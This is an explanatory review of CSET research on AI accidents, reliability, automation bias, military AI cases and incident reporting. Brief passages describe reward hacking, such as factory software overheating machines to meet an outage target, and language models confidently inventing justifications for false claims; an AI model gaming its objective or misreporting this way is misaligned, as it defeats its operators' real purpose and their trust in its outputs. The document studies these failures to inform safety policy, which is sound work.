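# CSET's research on AI accidents and reliability, 2021 to 2024

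## The 2021 brief on AI accidents and its use of scenarios

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. Its researchers write for policymakers, as in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of primers on problems in machine learning. Between 2021 and 2024, CSET published research on how AI systems fail by accident, how far engineers can make them reliable, and how governments might record failures and learn from them. The researchers drew on invented scenarios, technical reviews, historical cases, coded reports of real incidents, and comparisons with reporting systems in other industries.

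The scenarios come from *AI Accidents*, a short policy brief published in July 2021. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned US policymakers that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, was powerful but fragile, and that companies, governments and armed forces were about to build it into critical systems anyway. Zachary Arnold was then a research fellow at CSET, and Helen Toner was its director of strategy.

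The 2021 brief defines an AI accident as harm from an AI system that fails in a way nobody intended. It distinguishes accidents from deliberate misuse, such as an adversary's drone swarm or an authoritarian government's use of algorithms to discriminate by race. Many people already worried about misuse, and the brief argues that accidents deserve the same urgency, partly because AI will be everywhere, unlike nuclear plants and space shuttles, and partly because old software stays in use. Airlines and stock exchanges still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, so a fragile model from 2020 could stay in service long after researchers have learned to build better ones.

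### Robustness, specification and assurance

Arnold and Toner sorted accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance, a scheme they credited to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. According to the overview in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, all three are a concern because engineers had no way to guarantee an extremely low chance of failure for a machine learning system, as they can for an aircraft control system they have validated.

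A system is robust if it keeps working safely when it receives unusual or unexpected inputs. A common threat to robustness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. A model learns patterns that fit its training data, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. In one of the brief's stories, a phone app screens users' skin for early signs of cancer. The developer trained the app mainly on data from northern Europe and field-tested it on very similar data, so the test results were excellent even though the app missed cancers on dark skin. Public health researchers notice the problem only years later, after seeing a rise in late-stage diagnoses among Black patients.

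Specification is whether a system's objective matches what its designers want. For sorting photographs of cats, a simple rule such as "make as few labelling errors as possible" comes close enough. For a social media feed, "maximise engagement" leaves out much that a human employee would have inferred, so the system may promote conspiracy theories because they are very engaging. In reward hacking, an extreme form of this problem, a system meets its stated objective without serving the purpose behind it. This can happen because training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designers did not foresee. Researchers have watched a boat in a video game set itself on fire to earn points. In the brief's fictional example, managers at a chip factory tell the software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats the lithography machines,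 which are worth more than $100 million each, and the packaging line has no outages because it has no chips to package and never starts.

Assurance concerns whether people can understand, monitor and control a system while it operates. Engineers check older kinds of automation with exhaustive tests or mathematical analysis, but a modern model performs millions or billions of calculations for every action, and no test programme can cover them all. Companies therefore check a sample of decisions by hand, which shows how the system behaves on average but almost nothing about extreme cases. Human monitors are also unreliable because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In the brief's ambulance story, software starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens on New Year's Day. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the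 system's odd decisions had always worked out before.

### Where the stories come from

The brief contains twelve fictional stories, six on robustness and three each on specification and assurance. Arnold and Toner wrote that they had based most of them on real incidents, and that all involve technology that existed or soon would. In the endnotes, they name an inspiration for ten of the twelve. The story of navigation apps steering drivers into a wildfire follows 2017 news reports from California quite closely. The skin-cancer app story is based on a magazine article about what might go wrong, and the story of a tricked targeting system is based on laboratory studies. The story of an airliner whose autopilot overrides its pilots is based on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, though Arnold and Toner say the plane did not use machine learning.

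"Phantom missile launches" is the most alarming of the twelve. US Strategic Command runs a missile defence system, Global Eye, that scans gigabytes of data a second and fires interceptors without waiting for human approval. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. The software mistakes the glare for a series of missile launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

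In the endnote, Arnold and Toner cite two real events. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. There is good precedent, then, for a false alarm and for people firing on the wrong target under time pressure, but none for the rest of the scenario. The scenario has no one in Petrov's role, which is a fair warning about automating that job, and it then requires a second misreading on the Chinese side. Each extra step is plausible but makes the whole scenario less probable, and Arnold and Toner don't estimate the probability of any step.

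In the first of the blackout story's two parts, a utility called Enercorp lets software named OptiVolt run its power stations. OptiVolt uses live data to predict profits minute by minute, starting plants when it expects a profit and shutting them down when it expects a loss. During a routine debugging exercise, an engineer at the regional grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of power into a public feed that OptiVolt monitors. The operator corrects the mistake within a few seconds, but by then OptiVolt has shut down several major plants, and the region loses power. The endnote lists Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, when a state employee sent a real warning to the public during a drill, and Google's use of machine learning to run its data centres. Here too a person made the real mistake, and the brief added the automatic reaction to it.

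A year later Enercorp has fixed that problem, and the new version, OptiVolt2, detects and discards obviously wrong inputs. Electricity prices then soar during an unprecedented heat wave, and OptiVolt2 keeps ramping plants up and down to profit from local price differences. Its objective does not count wear on the equipment. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and the blackouts return. This half of the story has no endnote, yet it may be more instructive than the first, because the earlier repair is irrelevant to it. The software is working from sound data and doing what Enercorp asked. The case also shows that the categories are somewhat loose. An unprecedented heat wave is the sort of unfamiliar condition that tests robustness, so a reader could reasonably file the story under robustness.

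### Risk factors and recommendations

Arnold and Toner used past accidents, with and without AI, to identify five conditions that they expected to make accidents more likely or more severe. The first is competitive pressure, because an organisation that fears falling behind will deploy buggy systems and cut corners on testing and operator training. Another is complexity, because a fault in one component spreads to others in ways that operators cannot foresee or easily trace. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Users may lack training, or may be trained but stop paying attention after months without problems. The last condition is the number of copies in use. If every car in a fleet uses the same image-recognition software, a flaw in it affects every car, just as a flaw in Microsoft Windows exposes a large share of the world's computers.

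Their recommendations went to the federal government:

- Set up a repository where companies and agencies share reports of AI accidents and near misses, on the model of existing systems in aviation and cybersecurity. To get companies to take part, the government could protect commercial secrets, set common reporting standards or make some disclosures compulsory.
- Pay for safety research. Government and industry were spending billions a year on AI research and development, and almost none of it went to safety. Congress had called for research into "trustworthy AI" in its defence authorisation act for 2021, but nobody yet knew how much money would follow.
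- Build standards and the capacity to test against them. At the time there was no accepted definition of safe AI and no standard test for accident risk. The main proposal was a National AI Testbed, a digital platform with standardised datasets, code and test environments on which public and private developers could stress-test their systems. Congress would fund it and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, would create it.
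- Work with allies and through international standards bodies, and possibly with China, which faces the same accident risks.

### From possible to likely

A scenario can persuade readers that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often to expect one, and a vivid story may well leave them with too high an estimate. Arnold and Toner partly conceded this when they wrote that their exact scenarios might never occur. But in the same sentence they wrote that readers "should expect many like them" in the coming years, a forecast that the scenarios cannot support.

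The brief's case gets some support from a list of things that had already gone wrong: crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after false matches by facial recognition, a racially biased algorithm that many hospitals used to pick out high-risk patients, and social media algorithms that boosted harmful content. The brief also argues that as AI spreads into more settings, even the rarest malfunctions are bound to occur. The arithmetic is sound. If a malfunction has a chance *p* of occurring in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a one-in-a-million fault has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million uses. But the formula needs a value for *p*, and in 2021 nobody had one for any of the twelve scenarios. It also doesn't measure severity, and a fault that is certain to occur somewhere may only affect a film recommendation.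 And when thousands of machines run the same software, their uses aren't independent, so failures come in clusters. The proposal for a shared repository makes most sense as a way to fill the gap in knowledge about frequencies, which a good set of incident reports might supply.

The brief also uses the word "accident" more broadly than its definition allows. In the scenario about the tricked targeting system, insurgents steal the source code of an Air Force program and use it to design graphics that fool the software. They paint some on their own vehicles, which the program then ignores, and others on school buses, which it marks as enemy. Air Force analysts order strikes on the buses, killing 140 children. This is an accident only from the Air Force's side, since the insurgents intended it, and much of the remedy is ordinary security, starting with the contractor's server from which the code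 was stolen. Discriminatory software is hard to classify for a different reason. Arnold and Toner listed unexpected racial and gender discrimination among the accidents already in the news, yet a biased algorithm may be running exactly as it did in testing, without any malfunction. A policymaker who wanted to count accidents, or require companies to report them, would first have to decide whether deliberate attacks and this kind of bias qualify.

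In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in eight. They concluded that most incidents are accidental, if the sample is representative. The count of eight is debatable because in two of those cases they treated the software itself as the malicious party. One of the two involved a set of Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits.

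Their paper is more useful as an alternative to the three categories. Williams and Yampolskiy started from normal accident theory rather than looking for the root cause of a failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory, argued that some accidents are unavoidable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one quickly reaches the others. An analyst using their method rates a whole system before anything goes wrong, considering the delay between the AI's output and its effect, how well operators can observe the system, how often they look, and how easily they can correct it. Then, for each thing the AI can affect, the analyst estimates the worst damage a malicious person could do with it, the coupling and complexity around it, the energy involved, and the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well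 they understand it.

Global Eye shows the practical difference most clearly. An engineer using the three categories has to guess whether the trouble will come from a strange input, a bad objective or an inattentive crew. Williams and Yampolskiy's rules do not require that guess. Because the delay is tiny, the potential damage is enormous and nobody can recall an interceptor, the system needs human oversight and conventional safeguards that do not depend on AI, whatever the fault turns out to be. The categories are better for deciding what to repair. The two approaches do overlap, since Arnold and Toner also cited Perrow, and their risk factors of speed, complexity and distracted users describe whole systems as well.

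Neither approach yields probabilities, and expert ratings can be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most about $200 of damage. They then added a footnote about a similar machine that had caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. Paramedics had to free her.

### A test case from 2026

Later events allow a rough check on the risk factors. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running its driverless taxis on freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and that another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides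 everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It was the second such pause of the year. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in the spring, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Of the factors, the number of copies fits best. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* put the recall that followed the spring incidents at 4,000 vehicles, after 13 cases of cars in closed construction zones. Speed fits in part, since the cars could enter the zones without slowing down and had nobody at the wheel. Untrained users are hardly relevant, and the coverage has no evidence for or against competitive pressure. The recall notice quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* gave two causes for the behaviour, which seem to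 fall under two of the three types of failure. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, which is a robustness failure, or might wrongly prioritise avoiding other hazards, which looks more like a specification failure.

The brief describes a similar scenario in which a taxi company sends a software update to its whole driverless fleet, the cars mistake a face on bus advertisements for a pedestrian, and their sudden braking causes thousands of collisions. Waymo's cars shared a flaw in much the same way, so Arnold and Toner had the mechanism about right, but the harm so far has been much smaller than in their scenario. The company said that the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

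Waymo also publishes a crash rate, which the scenarios lack. By its own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers over comparable routes, or 82% fewer. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower rate, 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These are strong results for city driving, but they do not answer the regulator, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles were driven by a system that may no longer be the one on the road.

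## Reliability studies and military accident cases

In the 2021 brief's missile scenario, Global Eye's software misidentifies a glare with high confidence. A system that could detect when it was uncertain could have left the decision to a person. *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a June 2024 paper by Tim Rudner and Helen Toner in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, examines whether engineers can build such systems. It concludes that they can in the laboratory, but cannot guarantee that the systems will detect uncertainty reliably in use.

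### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Rudner and Toner's example is a model that examines scans of the eye for retinal disease. Take 100 scans that the model rates 80% likely to show disease. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of those patients have the disease and 20 do not. The same has to hold at every other level, so for any probability *p*:

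P(disease | the model states *p*) = *p*

If 95 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would be under-confident, and if only 60 were, it would be over-confident. Doctors can act on calibrated probabilities. They would probably order more tests for a patient with a 30% chance of disease than for one with a 0.1% chance, though a yes-or-no classifier would call both healthy. But a calibrated model can still be useless. If one patient in ten has the disease, a model that gives every scan 10% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell sick patients from healthy ones.

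If a second hospital buys the software and its scanner produces slightly different images, the patterns the model uses to compute its score will also be different. The model might still rate 100 scans at 80% when only 55 of the patients are ill. The doctor's screen would look the same, so the staff would discover the problem only by following up the patients.

A model's raw scores are not a good way to detect this kind of problem. Training mainly rewards correct labels rather than accurate probabilities, so a score of 99.9% is not necessarily more reliable than one of 95%. The scores also have to add up to 100% across the available answers. If a bug lands on an envelope, software that reads handwritten zip codes must still divide 100% among the ten digits. Developers can't just add a "none of the above" option, because they would need training examples of everything that might belong there.

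### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

Deterministic methods train a single model to express high uncertainty on unfamiliar input. Developers train the model on one dataset, then show it a different one and reward it for high uncertainty. This works for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers thought of. They might train the eye-scan model to express high uncertainty on blurred images and still not prepare it for images from another manufacturer's scanner.

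An ensemble is a group of separately trained models. Its prediction is the average of their outputs, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation. If five models rate a scan at 78%, 79%, 80%, 81% and 82%, the average is 80% and the standard deviation is about 1.4 points. If the ratings are 20%, 30%, 60%, 85% and 95%, the standard deviation is about 29 points, and a doctor should look again. Models tend to agree on inputs like their training data and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so ensembles often work well in practice, though training several models is expensive. But five models trained on the same hospital's images can all make the same mistake, and the ensemble's measured uncertainty will then be low even though its prediction is wrong.

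Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, engineers check how far a model's predictions missed on data held back from training, then put a margin around each new prediction that would have covered, say, 95% of those misses. If 95% of past temperature forecasts were within three degrees, a forecast of 85°F becomes a range of 82°F to 88°F. The guarantee assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, and images from the second hospital's scanner do not. Rudner and Toner noted that the standard assumptions fail in all of their examples of problems that need better uncertainty estimates, and that users often cannot detect the failure.

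Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to a range of possible values for each of a network's parameters, instead of using one fixed number. The probabilities change with the data according to Bayes' rule, P(parameters | data) ∝ P(data | parameters) × P(parameters), and a prediction averages over all the possible settings. Rudner and Toner wrote that exact Bayesian inference would represent a model's uncertainty accurately, though that also depends on sensible starting assumptions. The exact calculation is infeasible for a modern neural network, and the approximations that researchers use don't guarantee accurate uncertainty estimates.

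Rudner and Toner still judged that these methods work in most settings and add a worthwhile layer of safety. This is compatible with their pessimism about guarantees, because most inputs are ordinary. But accidents tend to come from unusual inputs, and researchers can only test for the kinds of distribution shift they have thought of.

### What safety researchers were studying

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) tried to measure how much research was going into robustness, interpretability (making a model's inner workings understandable) and reward learning (having a model infer its objective from people instead of receiving it as a formula). They searched CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations.

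CSET researchers used a keyword search to find 42 research clusters in which at least 5% of the papers used a search term and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles per cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then sampled papers from those and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers looked relevant. The eight remaining safety clusters held 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in the nearly 2,000 clusters of AI research.

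Three of the eight clusters, with 6,154 papers in total, were about robustness. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all of them on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In a classic demonstration, researchers changed a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a classifier labelled it an ostrich. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of this topic had led researchers to neglect related problems.

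Their method makes that hard to judge. They left "distributional shift" out of the search terms because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning, but they included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security". A cluster on distribution shift could be included only if enough of its papers used another term on the list. The reason for the omission was sensible, but it probably biased the result towards deliberate attacks and away from accidents like the one with the scanner. None of the terms covered calibration either. The relevance estimates were also rough. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text gives 81% and the appendix 56%. The finding that safety was a tiny share of AI research seems more reliable than the breakdown within it, since even a count several times larger would still be small.

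### Automation bias in three cases

A confidence score is useful only if the person who sees it responds sensibly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied past accidents to find out why people rely too heavily on automated systems, whether by failing to act because the machine gave no alert or by following a wrong instruction. The researchers looked for causes in users, technical design and organisations, with one case study for each.

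The Tesla case concerns users. In 2016, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened shortly afterward. According to Kahn and colleagues, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers received a summary they could skip but no training, and by April 2024 the regulator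 was investigating the update as well.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that a gap between what users expect and what a system can do encourages the bias. They recommended qualification standards for users. But the regulator also found that Autopilot's design did too little to keep drivers engaged.

The design example comes from aviation, where the users are highly trained. Airbus software sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing's lets pilots override its limits if they insist. Both approaches have good safety records, but both have also failed. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall amid the many alerts. Some analysts blamed years of automation for eroding pilots' skills.

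Boeing's case is the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The company had added software called MCAS to prevent stalls but had not explained it well to pilots, contrary to its own principle of designing around their training and experience. Federal investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The case clearly shows bad communication, but it is a weak example of automation bias because pilots can hardly trust software too much when they barely know about it.

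The military case comes closest to a controlled comparison because the US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems with very similar automatic functions. Either can fire without human input. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the wrong target.

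The Navy taught its AEGIS crews to make decisions themselves and to expect equipment to fail, yet the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down the Iranian airliner. The system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, already fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military one. More human control had not removed the risk, and it can even add some. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the Navy tells to keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches because the computer controls the aircraft more safely.

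These cases are good evidence of how people and machines fail together. They do not show how often such failures happen, or whether the Army's policy was more dangerous than the Navy's, since that comparison rests on a handful of events 15 years apart. Of the systems involved, only Tesla's clearly depends on machine learning.

### An experiment on trust in AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had tested one of the causes directly. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the CSET study, which cites the experiment, so the two are not independent. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, much as the Patriot and AEGIS crews had to. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or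 a human analyst, and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

When the advice came from AI, the likelihood of switching was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also switched more when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and less when they themselves had done well during practice. If this pattern is right, a short briefing could make operators more trusting without improving their judgment. That would be a reason to prefer the demanding qualifications that Kahn and colleagues later proposed over Tesla's optional notes.

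The effect is modest. The main regressions explained at most about 2% of the variation in switching, and only 25 people fully answered both knowledge questions, so the expert end of the curve is based on few people. Switching isn't always a mistake, because an adviser is partly there to correct wrong answers. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI grew. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledged that they had tested the general public on a single military task. Horowitz (2026) has since suggested, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that AI's effect on relations between nuclear powers may also change as militaries gain experience with it.

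### Blaming the software's development

Kahn and colleagues wrote that AEGIS worked correctly aboard the Vincennes. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argued that this sets too low a standard. The AEGIS display gave an aircraft's altitude but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out in combat by subtracting readings taken at different moments. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had pushed unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator. The Navy's official 153-page investigation report does not mention RCA.

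Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, attributes such flaws to the "waterfall" model of software development. A contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence, and its operators can try it only when changes have become too expensive. Ding found the same pattern behind the Patriot incidents, which made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises. He also found the pattern in the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The crew found the ship's touch-screen steering confusing, and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment.

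For contrast, Ding described the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the unit repaired it within 12 hours.

Ding's evidence is persuasive on why particular screens were bad, but less so on why the accidents happened when they did. The waterfall model was the norm in military procurement, so it was also in use during the years without accidents. The Kabul case is a single 17-day operation involving planning software, and Ding conceded that a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch. Still, if the display was wrong from the start, qualifying operators and rewriting doctrine come too late. His account shifts the remedy to how the military buys software, which Kahn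 and colleagues' design recommendations barely cover.

### Safety ideas and national security

CSET's writers took their three types of failure from DeepMind's safety team, which was concerned with machine learning in general, and applied them to weapons and rivalry between states. Toner explained part of the reasoning to Tadjdeh in *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*, an interview for *National Defense* magazine. She considered the military a particularly high-risk area because failure is more likely there and weapons raise the stakes, and she named robustness as a top concern. That concern fits the eye-scan example, because an army trains its software on the data it has and then uses it against an enemy who is trying to do something new.

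Hoffman and Kim followed the consequences further in CSET's 2023 report *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*. They described how a technical failure could widen a crisis in three ways:

- Accidental escalation: an attack that uses AI, or interferes with the enemy's AI, has effects that nobody foresaw.
- Inadvertent escalation: a badly trained, insecure or misapplied system gives leaders false information, and they act on it.
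- Deliberate escalation: a government discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems, doubts that its forces would work or survive in a war that looks imminent, and decides to act first.

Hoffman and Kim argued that leaders want AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but the chance that the AI will fail adds new uncertainty. They advised militaries to use AI for narrow questions, leave judgements about the enemy's intentions to people, and require safeguards such as confidence metrics. Those metrics would be least reliable in a crisis between nuclear powers, when leaders would need them most, because such a crisis is unlikely to resemble the training data.

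Hoffman and Kim also expanded on the 2021 brief's suggestion of working with China. They recommended that the United States explain its own safeguards, help develop technical ones that benefit both sides, and commit to restraint in attacking AI systems where escalation is a danger. The promise of restraint is the most relevant to deliberate escalation and the hardest to verify, because a successful intrusion is secret. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, pointed to a more immediate gap. Nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, but the shipboard defences that might be involved in a naval confrontation did not.

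### Structural causes

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural causes. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a machine failed or a person intended harm. But a technology can also change everyone's incentives. Suppose AI allows one country to track another's missile submarines. Even if the software works as intended and nobody abuses it, the second country now has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses the ability to retaliate.

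Arnold and Toner answered part of this objection by naming competitive pressure as a structural cause of ordinary accidents. Their account does not cover the submarine case, where AI changes the competition even without an accident. Most of their remedies leave the pressure in place. A testbed can show that a system is unsafe, but a commander who expects the enemy to deploy first may deploy it anyway. Only the proposal for international cooperation addresses rivalry between states. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gave a reason to think such cooperation will be difficult to design. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so governments have no single weapon to count and limit.

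Hoffman and Kim came closer to a structural account, since in the deliberate route they describe, doubt about a system causes the damage whether or not the system would have failed. Ding adds a structural cause within one country: established defence contractors profit from waterfall contracts and have little reason to give them up.

### The position in 2025

By April 2025 the emphasis had moved from spectacular failures to commanders' routine use of AI. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) examined systems that help officers follow a battle, plan operations and predict what will happen. They asked whether a system's scope is clear, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well it and its users work together. Their concerns include distribution shift, automation bias, and the tendency of large language models to present false information confidently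 and invent justifications for it.

They also distinguished uncertainty about physical processes from uncertainty about an enemy's behavior, which the calibration paper does not do. Engineers can model how a shell explodes because physical laws govern it. No similar laws predict what an enemy will do, data on war are scarce, and the enemy may be feeding the sensors false information. Better methods cannot remove that kind of uncertainty. Militaries have long been careless about the difference, relying on models of whole campaigns even though researchers have adequately validated very few models of anything beyond physics.

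The recommendations are that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use a system, that operators train on it and, for lethal operations, pass examinations, and that units renew their certification regularly. These build on the automation-bias study, but they largely leave out procurement and competition between states. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets or courses of action.

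ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) states the technical concern more strongly, warning that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will be confidently wrong in another and that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice. This may not happen in every case, but the eye-scan example shows how it could. Probasco and colleagues' remaining proposals would at least help units learn from such failures afterwards. Each unit would have a Responsible AI officer, who would document software flaws and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority, as the armed services already do for other mishaps.

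## What CSET learned from coding reported AI incidents

Arnold and Toner had no figures for how often AI systems fail, and a handful of military accidents was not enough to calculate them. CSET's other source of evidence was the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, the database's executive director, McGregor (2026), traced it to a spreadsheet from 2018. CSET worked with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and research organisations, to create the database itself.

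CSET staff contributed to most parts of the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *About* page, Zachary Arnold contributed significantly to the criteria for what counts as an incident. He, Helen Toner and three colleagues also collected a large number of cases that are still waiting for entry. Toner is now an emeritus board member with no role in governance. Heather Frase, who led CSET's work on AI assessment before leaving the center, is one of the board's three voting members. CSET's researchers therefore knew the data well, but they were not independent reviewers of it.

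### How editors turn reports into incidents

Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article but may be a court filing or a regulator's notice. Editors decide which event it describes and file it under an incident number. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The system does not count as a cause if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

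If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, editors file the news story and the regulator's notice under the same incident number. They keep hazards that have not yet led to any event separate, as "issues".

Some events are hard to divide into separate incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discussed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database uses one incident number for thousands of families, and another for a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. The number of incidents therefore does not show how many failures occurred or how many people were harmed.

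### Deployment as an experiment

In *AI Incident Collection* (2023), Frase and Dixon explained why incident records are worth collecting. They described the worldwide adoption of AI as an experiment already under way, in which people learn much about a system's behaviour only after its release, when it can hurt someone. Nobody controls this experiment, so the suitable method is an observational study, in which investigators record what happens in a consistent form.

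Frase and Dixon drew a lesson from banking about what incident records should include. US law required banks to file a highly structured report on any transaction over $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. The government later added a suspicious activity report with room for free text, which is harder to analyse but much better for detecting new kinds of crime. Incident records similarly need fixed fields for counting and free text for what those fields don't anticipate.

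The comparison with an observational study is incomplete, though, because the AIID contains only cases where something went wrong, whereas researchers who study a drug's side effects usually have some idea of how many people took it.

### The first hundred cases

CSET created its first coding scheme in 2021 and used it to apply the 2021 brief's categories to 100 real incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders classified 72 of the incidents as accidents and four as deliberate or expected, with 24 unclear. They found specification failures in 45 incidents, robustness failures in 35 and assurance failures in 16, with some incidents having more than one kind. This mix differed somewhat from that of the brief's fictional stories, half of which were about robustness.

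Most of the harm was small. Coders rated it negligible in 46 incidents and severe in six, although people died in eight. They found that harm had occurred in 41 incidents and had nearly occurred in 15, but they could not tell in the other 44. A scheme for sorting accidents is of limited use if coders cannot tell whether harm occurred, and CSET's second scheme began with that problem.

### A definition of AI harm

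Drawing on this experience, Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, proposed a framework that other organisations could adapt. It has four required elements:

1. an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that experiences
2. a harm event or a harm issue, with
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

In a harm event, harm definitely occurred, whereas in a harm issue it did not, but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and injures a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, a type of harm issue in which only luck or unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the junction is empty, the failure is still a harm issue, because the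 car could plausibly hit someone another day.

The software has the same fault in all three versions, and an engineer could learn as much from the version with the empty junction as from the one with the injury. But a journalist is unlikely to write about an empty junction, so a database built from news will mostly miss failures that reveal a fault without hurting anyone.

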